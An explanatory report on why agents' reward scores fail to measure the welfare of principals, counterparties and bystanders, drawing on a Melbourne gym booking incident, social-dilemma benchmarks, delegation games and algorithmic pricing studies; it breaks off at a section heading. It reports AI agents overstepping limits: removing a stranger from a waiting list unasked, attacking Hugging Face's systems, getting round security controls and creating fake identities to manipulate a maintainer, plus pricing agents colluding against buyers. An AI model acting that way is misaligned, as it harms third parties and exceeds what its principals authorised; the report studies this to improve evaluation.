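# Measuring the welfare of people affected by multi-agent AI systems

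## AI agents, their rewards and the people they affect

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. When several agents act in the same setting, researchers usually judge them by the scores they collect, such as points won in a game or deals closed in a simulated market. Those scores don't measure the welfare of the people affected, meaning how well things go for them. These people include both those who use agents and those who don't. Tuquero (2026) points out in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that someone without an agent may still meet one in a company's customer service chat. Measuring these people's welfare takes different data, and often a different kind of study.

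### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a Melbourne man had asked an AI agent to book him into popular classes at his gym. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*, which draws on the ABC report, the agent first booked places months further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed another member from the list, which he had not asked it to do. He told it to undo this, but it could not. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, the agent wrote that the removed member had been first on the list and that the man had moved from fourth to third.

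The evidence for this case is thin. The events date from April and are known from the user's own account. He has since deleted the blog post describing them, and he declined to give the BBC an interview. The company behind the booking software told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. The retellings also disagree. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the user took first place, which doesn't fit the agent's message. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, lends the account credibility but adds no new facts, since ASD (2026) cites the ABC report and mentions no inquiry of its own. The case is useful as a reported example because the roles in it are so easy to tell apart.

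The man is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The gym is a counterparty, which the agent deals with directly but does not act for. The removed member is a bystander, who neither directed an agent nor dealt with one. All three are affected parties, meaning that the agents' actions can change their welfare.

Some cases fit these roles less neatly. Digi24, a Romanian outlet, retells a Guardian article in which the law professor Jeannie Paterson imagines a guest who asks an agent to review a disappointing rental. The agent posts ten reviews, the listing's rating collapses and the business may fail. The owner is close to a counterparty, though the agent never communicates with them. Travellers who later rely on the rating are bystanders.

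Some bystanders at the gym also gained, because the members who were second and third on the list each moved up a place. The agent's success was only weakly linked to its principal's interest. Suppose that nobody else left the list and that the removed member did not rejoin in time. The removal then changed the principal's outcome only if exactly three places opened in the class. If one or two opened, the principal, now third, still missed the class, and if four or more opened, he would have got in from fourth place anyway. The removed member lost a class if even one place opened. If only one did, it went to the member who had been second, who had not asked for anything.

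How much the removed member lost is unknown. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has identified this person and that nothing in the account suggests anyone explained the missing booking to them. The agent's message described them as rejoining at the back of the queue. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "consumers" and "business" as affected stakeholders, next to explanatory text that the monitor labels as AI-generated. It doesn't estimate either group's losses. According to Digi24, police in Victoria saw no apparent offence, so a criminal case is unlikely to establish what the member lost.

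### The parts of a multi-agent evaluation

Only one agent acted in Melbourne. If a second member on the gym's waiting list had used the same software, the setting would have been multi-agent, meaning that the result of each agent's actions depends on what the other does. A multi-agent evaluation tests such a setting and consists of an environment, several agents, a scoring rule and a report. A laboratory could build one around a gym waiting list and could include a person's welfare in any of these four parts.

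The environment is the world in which the agents act. Its designers decide what it can contain, what each agent can observe and do, and how the world changes in response. For the gym, they would need a list of members, a number of places and commands to book and cancel. They could also record how much each member wants the class, or whether someone has arranged childcare to attend it. Simulated users, which are language models that play people in an evaluation, could stand in for the members, so that a removed member could ask what had happened or complain. The simpler and more common design represents each member as a row in a database. Once an agent deletes that row, the environment no longer represents the member, so nothing later in the run can show a loss to them.

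Each agent has a model, a set of tools and instructions. Often, the principal is represented only by those instructions. "Move me up the list" doesn't specify whether the man would accept a place if a stranger lost out, and he said he would not have. Evaluators could describe the principal in more detail, including wishes the agent can learn only by asking, and then check the outcome against those wishes instead of the instruction.

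Anyone measuring welfare also has to record which person is behind each agent. One person can run several, as Tuquero notes. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a single task that an agent spreads over thousands of subagents. Weinstock is concerned about legal liability, but having many agents per person also distorts averages. A mean taken over agents counts a person with ten agents ten times and leaves out people who have none.

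The scoring rule produces the rewards. A reward is the number on which developers train or score an agent, and its total over an episode, one run of the test from start to finish, is the return. If agent $i$ receives reward $r_{i,t}$ at step $t$ of an episode lasting $T$ steps, its return is

$$G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

Developers often give later rewards less weight in training, but that doesn't affect the point here. A natural rule for the gym would give an agent one point for each place its principal moves up. No report suggests that anyone was scoring the agent in Melbourne while it worked, but under this rule its return would have been 1.

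The effect on a person is a different quantity. For person $j$ it is

$$\Delta W_j = W_j(\text{with the agents}) - W_j(\text{baseline})$$

where $W_j$ is that person's welfare and the baseline is the situation with which evaluators compare the agents' effects, for instance the same waiting list with no agents at work. The letter $i$ runs over agents and $j$ runs over people, and an ordinary scoring rule has no $j$ in it. A return can still track welfare under some conditions, most obviously when the principal is the only person affected and the reward captures what the principal wants.

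Evaluators can account for $j$ by putting effects on other people into the reward, so that an agent loses points for removing someone, or by computing $\Delta W_j$ separately and keeping it out of training. A penalty may change how the agents behave, but training then pushes them to avoid the penalty in any way that works, including by exploiting errors in how the designers measured the harm. Because the agents aren't trained on the separate measure, evaluators can still use it to check them. Both approaches need a proxy, a quantity evaluators measure in place of welfare because it is easier to obtain. One proxy is whether a member got into the class, which is crude because it treats a regular with a bad back the same as someone mildly curious about pilates.

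Finally, the table or chart that reports the results typically gives the agents' average or total return, perhaps with a task completion rate. It could also give a line for each affected party, including those who had no agent. This takes little extra work if the environment has kept the data. Later analysis can't recover data that the environment deleted, so researchers have to decide at the design stage to measure bystanders.

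### Scores, cooperation and benefit

Readers of such a report may want to know whether the agents scored well, whether they cooperated, and whether people were better off. These questions are easy to confuse. In particular, readers may assume that agents that cooperated also made people better off, because "cooperative" sounds like praise. An invented run of the gym test shows how the answers can differ.

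Six members are on a waiting list for two openings. Members 4 and 5 each have an agent that can remove one person from the list and earns a point for every position its principal moves up. The two agents exchange messages and agree not to remove each other's principals. One removes member 1 and the other removes member 2.

| Member | Place before | Place after | Agent's return | In class without agents | In class with agents |
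|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | removed | no agent | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | removed | no agent | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | no agent | no | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | no | no |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | no agent | no | no |

Each agent earned the maximum return of 2, since each removal can move each principal up by at most one place. The agents also cooperated, in the sense that they coordinated and refrained from harming each other's interests. For example, member 5's agent could have removed member 4 instead of member 2 and earned just as much.

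The people did less well than the agents. The number of members who attend the class is two with or without the agents, so if attendance is the proxy for welfare and every attendance counts the same, the gains and losses cancel. Member 5 has an agent with a perfect return and still misses the class, while member 3 gets in without an agent. The effects on members 1, 2 and 3 are spillovers, meaning effects on people who were not given the agent under study, and average returns would not show them.

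Even the claim that the gains and losses cancel depends on an aggregation rule, which combines several parties' gains and losses into one overall judgement. Adding up attendances is one such rule. The outcome would count as worse than the baseline under a rule that gave weight to having joined the queue first, or under a proxy that reflected the annoyance of members 1 and 2, who had kept the morning free.

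Some people can also benefit when agents cooperate badly and earn low returns. For example, the buyer pays less if two sellers' agents fail to cooperate in keeping a price high.

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale in a way that harmed an outsider. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tuquero, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that around 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages in a week and that around 700 were involved in the attack. The agents began to pick up tasks from one another, which would score highly on a measure of teamwork alone. But Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had data stolen and alerted the FBI.

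### Third parties in 2026

Agents that book travel, read email or make appointments have become more common, and billions of agents could soon be acting for people, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Reports of agents affecting outsiders have also multiplied in 2026. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that OpenAI said its agents had affected dozens of third parties by getting round security controls or causing other problems. It also describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate the human maintainer of a software project.

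Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary errands. The runs tested cyber security skills, and the Institute said it had set up some of the tasks so that the goal was difficult or impossible to reach as intended. In those tasks, some agents looked for other routes. The figure counts runs and OpenAI's "dozens" counts parties, so neither measures how much anybody lost.

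Many of the losses may be small. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, discusses a café that an AI agent manages. When the agent makes a mistake with an order, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a drawing of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back. Willison objects that experiments like this waste the time of people who never opted in. Lists of security incidents will not include the few minutes a supplier loses, and an evaluation that scored the agent on the café's takings would miss them too.

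ASD advises individuals to keep a human in the loop to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may interact with third-party services or other users. This helps, but the human is normally the principal, who may stand to gain from an action and may learn of it late, as the man in Melbourne did when the agent told him about the removal after it had happened.

The people affected may find out what an agent did even later. Live Science reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and that the government has criticised the company for taking almost three months to notify it. An evaluator who relied on complaints would have heard nothing from the gym member, and probably nothing from the government until September.

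## When a reward score tracks welfare

Researchers who test several agents in a game often add up the agents' returns and call the total "social welfare" or "collective welfare". The term comes from economics and game theory, where a social welfare function turns all the players' payoffs into one number. Economists usually think of the players as people and assume that a player's payoff captures how much that player likes an outcome. The same formula works on software agents, but their payoffs are numbers that a designer chose and may not correspond to anyone's welfare.

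### From apples to welfare

An influential early version modelled how people use common-pool resources such as fisheries and groundwater, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Economists had studied this with laboratory games in which participants steered a figure around a screen, collected resources and received pay in proportion to what they collected. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar game but replaces the participants with software agents that learn by trial and error. The agents earn reward by collecting apples. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 steps.

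Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could adequately describe how such a group was doing, so they introduced four. One is the "utilitarian metric", also called efficiency:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i}{T}\right]$$

Here $G_i$ is agent $i$'s return, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes. The other three measures are equality, which is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality; sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards; and peace, the average number of agents not in time-out. All four cover only the $N$ learning agents. Points were worth money to participants in the laboratory games, but here they had no value to anyone.

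The experiment also showed why the total alone wasn't enough. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so well that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Later, they learned to use the beam to put each other in time-out, where they couldn't harvest, and the apples had time to regrow. Efficiency recovered and slightly passed its original level, while peace kept falling. $U$ alone would have shown the recovery, but not that the agents achieved it by shutting each other out.

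Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, counts fewer players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, wanted to know whether agents can cope with strangers. They mix the agents under test, called the focal population, with background players that the focal agents never met in training. The main score is the focal per-capita return:

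$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and $m$ is the number of focal players. If a focal agent takes ten apples from a background player, the score goes up and the loss doesn't appear in it.

Leibo and colleagues saw this limit and suggested also measuring the background players' average return, as a possible indicator of how the agents might affect humans. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, repeat the suggestion but keep the focal return as the main score. They don't use the total over all players because in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, the total is always zero. That's a good reason if the aim is to rank learning algorithms across more than 50 games, but it doesn't make the focal return a measure of welfare.

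Newer work mostly measures welfare the same way. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games, gives each agent its own reward and trains agents on either that or a common reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses language models to produce the agents' strategies, but scores each episode with four social metrics of the kind that Perolat and colleagues introduced. It describes attacks on rivals in one game as reducing "total welfare", which refers to the apples that agents collect.

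*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. It compared ways of encouraging cooperation, including repeated play and binding contracts. Scores were the players' payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.07 with nothing added to encourage cooperation and 0.80 with contracts.

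These scores count only the players, so they leave out the buyers in the Traveler's Dilemma. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of this game, two sellers each set a price between \$2 and \$5. If both choose \$5, they earn 5 each, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning drives both down to \$2, where they earn 2 each. The outcome that scores 1 is therefore the one in which both sellers charge \$5, and buyers pay \$5 instead of \$2. Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at others' expense. The scores alone can't distinguish such collusion from cooperation that harms no one.

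### Four conditions for reading welfare from reward

Suppose that evaluators want to know whether total welfare went up, and that they have only the agents' rewards. (Other rules for combining people's gains and losses would need somewhat different conditions.) They can rely on the total reward if:

1. every affected party has a reward in the total;
2. each reward tracks the welfare of the party it represents;
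3. the rewards share a scale, so that a point means the same amount of welfare whoever gets it;
4. the match between reward and welfare survives optimisation, meaning that it still holds in the outcomes agents reach once they are trying hard to get reward.

It helps to write this out. Let $G_j(s)$ be the reward that represents person $j$ in outcome $s$, and let $W_j(s)$ be that person's welfare. Then

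$$G_j(s) = a_j W_j(s) + b_j + e_j(s)$$

where $a_j$ is the scale, $b_j$ is a constant that makes no difference when comparing outcomes, and $e_j(s)$ is whatever part of the reward doesn't track welfare. Adding up over the set $P$ of people who have a reward gives

$$\sum_{j \in P} G_j(s) = \sum_{j \in P} a_j W_j(s) + \sum_{j \in P} b_j + \sum_{j \in P} e_j(s)$$

This total ranks outcomes in the same order as total welfare if $P$ contains everyone affected, all the $a_j$ are equal and positive, and the errors $e_j(s)$ are zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since errors can cancel out by chance.

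In practice the errors are never exactly zero, and optimisation makes them matter more. Suppose that everyone is in the total and that all rewards share the scale $a$. Write $W(s)$ for total welfare and $E(s)$ for total error. Let $s^G$ be the outcome with the highest total reward and $s^W$ the outcome with the highest total welfare. Since $s^G$ has at least as much reward as $s^W$, it follows that

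$$W(s^W) - W(s^G) \le \frac{E(s^G) - E(s^W)}{a}$$

The welfare lost by maximising reward is therefore small if the error is about the same in both outcomes. But agents that search for high reward tend to choose outcomes where the error is large and positive, because the error raises the reward. An evaluator may have checked the reward against welfare in a thousand ordinary outcomes and still know little about the unusual one that the agents choose. For instance, the man in Melbourne wanted to move up the waiting list, but not by having his agent remove somebody. Researchers have also documented such failures in trained systems.

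### Multiplying a reward by ten

The need for a shared scale is easy to miss because the problem can't be seen in any one agent's behaviour. Suppose that outcome X gives agents A and B rewards of 1 and 5, and outcome Y gives them 2 and 3. X has the higher total, 6 to 5. If all of A's rewards are multiplied by ten, A's optimal behaviour stays the same, but Y now has the higher total, 23 to 15.

| Outcome | A's reward | B's reward | Total | Equality |
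|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Y, original | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 |
| X, A's reward times ten | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Y, A's reward times ten | 20 | 3 | 23 | 0.63 |

A still prefers Y, and B still prefers X. But Y now has the higher total, as it would with any multiplier above 2. On the equality metric of Perolat and colleagues, shown in the last column, X has replaced Y as the more equal outcome.

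The multiplier doesn't change what is best for each agent if each learns only from its own reward, but it does change what they are trying to achieve if both learn from the common total, one of the training options in *SocialJax*.

This problem is easy to miss in apple games because every agent gets the same number of points per apple. But if A and B stood for two people, one hungry and one not, equal points would imply that an apple matters equally to both, and nobody has tested that claim. Contracts raise a similar problem because they let one player transfer points to another. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers often make no sense outside a game, for example when someone is emotionally attached to the item being exchanged.

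If every party gets more in one outcome than in another, the first outcome has the higher total under any positive multipliers, so the comparison needs no shared scale. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. The main theorem in *CoopEval* shows that repeated play, contracts and the other mechanisms can in principle sustain an outcome that gives every player more than selfish play does. The paper's average scores involve trade-offs between players, so they need the stronger assumption that the players' rewards share a scale.

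### Leaving out the households

An invented example shows what happens when the total leaves someone out. Two delivery companies each use an agent to plan routes. The agents find that driving through a residential street saves time, and the companies gain \$40 and \$30 a day. Twenty households live on the street, and the noise and traffic cost each of them the equivalent of \$5 a day.

The agents' total reward rises by \$70, or \$35 per agent. The households lose \$100 between them, so the total over everyone affected falls by \$30. The score rises while this total falls, even though the other three conditions hold in the example. The dollars correctly measure what each party gains or loses, they are on one scale, and the agents aren't exploiting an error in anybody's reward.

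More data about the agents wouldn't help, because their returns would be the same however many households lived on the street. With 14 households, the new route's gains and losses would cancel, and with 10, its gains would exceed its losses by \$20. Training the two agents to cooperate better could even make things worse, for example if they coordinated their timetables so that both could use the street more often.

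### Delegation games

Even when the only people affected are those who use agents (the principals), an agent's reward may not match what its principal wants. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) worked out how much principals can lose from this mismatch. A delegation game has $n$ principals with one agent each, and only the agents act. Each outcome has a utility for every agent and every principal, a number that represents how much that party prefers the outcome. Agent $i$ pursues $u_i$, while $\hat{u}_i$ represents what its principal prefers. Anyone who uses reward to measure welfare is treating $u_i$ as if it were $\hat{u}_i$.

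Their example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road, with a penalty for congestion if both choose the same one. These are the payoffs:

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Cars' utilities | Cars' total | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | motorway | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| motorway | beachfront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
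| beachfront | motorway | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The cars reach their best total of 8 whenever they take different roads. The passengers' total also depends on which car takes which road, because the passenger in car 1 would like to see the beach. Their total is 10 if car 1 takes the beach road and 6 if car 2 does. An evaluator who had only the cars' scores couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

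Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to describe what can go wrong, each between 0 and 1:

- Individual alignment, $IA_i$, is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To compute it, they put both utilities into a standard form (subtract a constant, then divide by the overall size) and measure the distance between them. A value of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. With a simplified distance, car 1 gets $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and car 2 gets $\tfrac{5}{6}$.
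- Individual capability, $IC_i$, is how well an agent does by its own lights, given what the others do. If its worst available choice would earn 0 and its best would earn 10, an agent that earns 9 has a capability of 0.9.
- Collective alignment, $CA$, is how closely the agents' preferences agree with the preferences of the agents as a group. For the cars it is $\tfrac{1}{3}$, since both want the motorway to themselves.
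- Collective capability, $CC$, is how far the agents get beyond what they would achieve by each looking after itself. The starting point is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game that means both cars on the motorway, for a total of 6. The best possible total is 8, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees the cars at least 7 if neither makes serious mistakes of its own.

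A good total for the cars does not determine the passengers' total. If the cars randomise between roads and average a total of exactly 7, the passengers' total can be anywhere from 7.5 to about 9.1 when car 1 favours the beachfront, but only about 5.5 to 5.7 when it nearly always takes the motorway.

The central result puts a ceiling on the principals' loss:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i(1 - IA_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R(\sigma)$$

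The left side is the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had, $\hat{w}_\star$, and what they get when the agents play $\sigma$. On the right, the sum over $i$ is the loss from misaligned agents, which is larger when a principal has strong preferences (a large $\hat{m}_i$). The constant $K$ depends on how one measures distance. The difference $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the loss from individual mistakes, where $w_0$ is the agents' average welfare in their worst equilibrium and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst they might get given their actual capabilities. The term with $CC$ is the loss from failing to cooperate, where $w_\star$ is the best average the agents could reach. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals' units.

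The remainder $R(\sigma)$ is the scale problem again. For each principal and agent, the ratio $r_i = \hat{m}_i / m_i$ is the strength of the principal's preferences divided by the strength of the agent's. The remainder is zero if these ratios are all equal, or if all the agents want the same thing. Otherwise, agents that are perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative can still choose an outcome that is worse for the principals overall. Suppose that the original numbers for X and Y are what the two principals get, but that A's agent runs on rewards ten times as large. Such agents choose Y because their rewards total 23 there and 15 under X, although the principals' total is higher under X. Sourbut and colleagues prove that these agents always reach an outcome where no principal can gain without another losing, but that reaching the highest total for the principals also requires matching scales.

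Aligning each agent with its principal isn't enough either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that faithfully and competently serve their principals can both end up with almost nothing, because each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time and holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The upper bound on welfare loss was looser in larger games, so a high bound doesn't mean that the principals lose much.

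An evaluator would normally have to estimate the four measures from a limited record of the agents' behavior. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate by comparing the agents' and principals' payoffs across the recorded outcomes. Capability is much harder because it depends on how good the alternatives were, and capable agents may never choose the bad ones. Sourbut and colleagues get upper limits on capability by assuming that no utility is negative and that the evaluator can watch the agents act both separately and together.

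To use this method to measure welfare, an evaluator needs a record of the principals' payoffs as well as the agents'. A reward score alone doesn't provide the principals' payoffs, so the method can test whether reward matches welfare but can't replace measuring the principals' welfare. The record also has to cover the outcomes that matter. Sourbut and colleagues note that if the comparison gives some outcomes no weight, an agent and its principal can look perfectly aligned while disagreeing about those outcomes. This is a problem if optimisation later leads the agents to those outcomes.

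Only the principals count in $\hat{w}$. The people who live along the beachfront road have no utility in the game, and the extensions that Sourbut and colleagues propose, such as letting principals act or have several agents, don't add them. One could add them without changing the mathematics by treating each resident as a principal whose "agent" has only one possible action and shares the resident's preferences. In the delivery example, driving through the street would then register as a failure to cooperate, since the total over all 22 parties would be higher if the companies stayed out. This would first require finding out how much the traffic harms each household.

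### The case for reward scores

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to keep using returns. Returns are easy to compute. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions from language models and could score every one from a table of payoffs. Asking somebody how each decision affected them would have required a very large study. Returns are also exact, because two people who compute the return of the same episode get the same number. They are repeatable too, so different laboratories can run new agents through the same scenario and compare results.

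Reward scores are also valid measures when the designer builds the true payoffs into the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues assume that a player's utility captures everything the player cares about, and note that the games wouldn't be real dilemmas otherwise. The score can show whether language models cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with given payoffs, because the game contains only the players and their points. Similarly, in the laboratory games with paid participants, the score tracks at least the players' earnings, because the total includes everyone in the game and each point is worth the same amount of cash.

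Returns can also reveal problems for a group. Perolat and colleagues could see the orchard's collapse in the agents' returns, without any human data: agents which had each learned to harvest faster were all getting less. It would be reasonable to worry about a real fishery run by similar agents, but much less reasonable to infer from a high return that the fishery's customers and neighbours were doing well.

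Agapiou and colleagues take a similar view of Melting Pot. They write that measuring the social consequences of AI in the real world will always be desirable, and that simulated societies let researchers start thinking about those consequences earlier.

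## Cases in which reward rose and people were worse off

A program that sets a shop's prices is usually judged only by the shop's profit, and much of the extra profit from a higher price comes from customers paying more. Some of the most thorough evidence that agents can score better while other people do worse therefore comes from pricing. Researchers have found similar results with language models trained to win over customers and voters, and with assistants whose users rate their advice.

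### Pricing by trial and error

A supracompetitive price is higher than competing sellers would normally charge. Human sellers can reach such prices by agreeing not to undercut each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would reach them without any agreement.

Their simulated market has two sellers that set prices at the same moment in each period. A formula then determines how much each one sells: the cheaper product sells more, and some buyers go without if both are expensive. Each seller uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table has an entry for every combination of a price the seller could charge now and the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 3,375 entries. Suppose that a seller charges $p$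 after the pair of prices $s$, earns $\pi_t$ and arrives at a new pair $s'$. It then corrects one entry:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{p'} Q_t(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate, and $\delta$ controls how much future profit counts. The sellers start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to whichever price has the highest entry. They can't communicate, they know nothing about the market at first, and nobody tells them to keep prices high.

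Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale between two benchmarks:

$$\Delta_\pi = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller once learning has settled down, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit if one owner controlled both sellers. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one seller undercut the other, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. With three or four sellers the effect was smaller but still substantial.

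An evaluator can calculate the buyers' loss from the demand formula, but not from the sellers' profits alone. Economists often measure buyers' benefit from a market as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. The table applies the standard calculation to this market's parameters, scaled to 100 potential purchases per period. The middle column assumes that both sellers charge the same steady price and uses a profit gain of 0.85, about the average in Calvano and colleagues' main example.

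| | Competition | Profit gain of 0.85 | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Purchases | 94 | 84 | 73 |
| Sellers' total profit | 44.6 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 71.5 | 45.2 | 32.7 |
| Profit plus surplus | 116.1 | 109.2 | 100.2 |

The sellers gain 19.5 between the first and second columns, and the buyers lose 26.3. Most of the buyers' loss comes from the higher price that 84 of them still pay. The rest falls on those who would have bought at the competitive price and now don't. Only one of the four conditions for reading welfare from reward fails here, the requirement that the total include a reward for every affected party.

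High prices could also have come from programs that hadn't learned properly. Firms would soon drop a program that overcharged by mistake, so Calvano and colleagues checked for this by lowering $\delta$, which made the sellers care less about future profits. When $\delta$ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16, of which about 0.12 could be due to rounding to the 15 permitted prices. The sellers had therefore learned to price almost competitively when a future price war hardly mattered to them.

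With typical settings, however, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that in some studies Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude, and that collusion can break down when programs move from their training environment to the market. It also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning much.

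Those doubts are serious for predicting what Q-learning would do in a real shop, but later theory suggests that high prices don't depend on such elaborate strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers have a nonzero chance of getting stuck at high prices forever, even if neither punishes the other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reaches a similar result for programs that estimate demand from past sales and then choose the best price for that estimate. If two such programs happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers to the other. A program that leaves its rival out of the estimate can then underestimate how much higher prices put customers off, and raise its price again. Buyers pay more in such cases, though economists disagree about whether to call them collusion.

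### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the 850,000 periods of practice because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into a market with the same kind of demand. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer program.

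Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged more experimentation, including risky options, and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first, where the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly level. In some runs, prices rose above the monopoly price, where buyers lose more and sellers also earn less than they could.

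Neither version would strike most shop owners as an instruction to overcharge. The agents' knowledge didn't explain the difference either, because agents given the profitability version said, when asked, that undercutting normally increases sales. The agents' notes offered a better clue. Among about 88,000 sentences of plans, Fish and colleagues found 239 that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes made a difference, they rewound runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price.

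These runs date from December 2023 and January 2024 and used a model that is now old. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, when demand is noisy, and when the two sellers use different kinds of pricing agents.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares ways of deploying language model agents, with differences such as what they remember, what they see and how often they update their prices. A set-up like Fish and colleagues' lost 12.9 per cent of the welfare that buyers and sellers together would have had under competition, while another lost only 0.8 per cent. The same model can therefore price competitively in one deployment and overcharge in another, so a shop's use of a language model does not by itself show that buyers are harmed.

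This is a good reason not to generalise from one set-up, but evaluators still can't rely on the profit score, because they have to look at prices to find out which kind of deployment they have. No obvious setting guarantees low prices, and giving agents less information about their rivals' prices doesn't automatically make them compete. The comparison also includes a market in which the sellers' products are identical and total welfare is fixed, so a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. Total welfare would not change there when buyers lost money, but the average price would show the loss.

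One possible remedy is to deduct some of the buyers' loss from the agents' payoffs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests this by deducting expected legal damages, and also tests changing the instructions and adding a participant to the market.

Giving buyers their own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit biases in the language models that shop for people. Their strategies complement each other, and consumers end up worse off even though the platforms and sellers never agreed to work together.

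### German petrol stations

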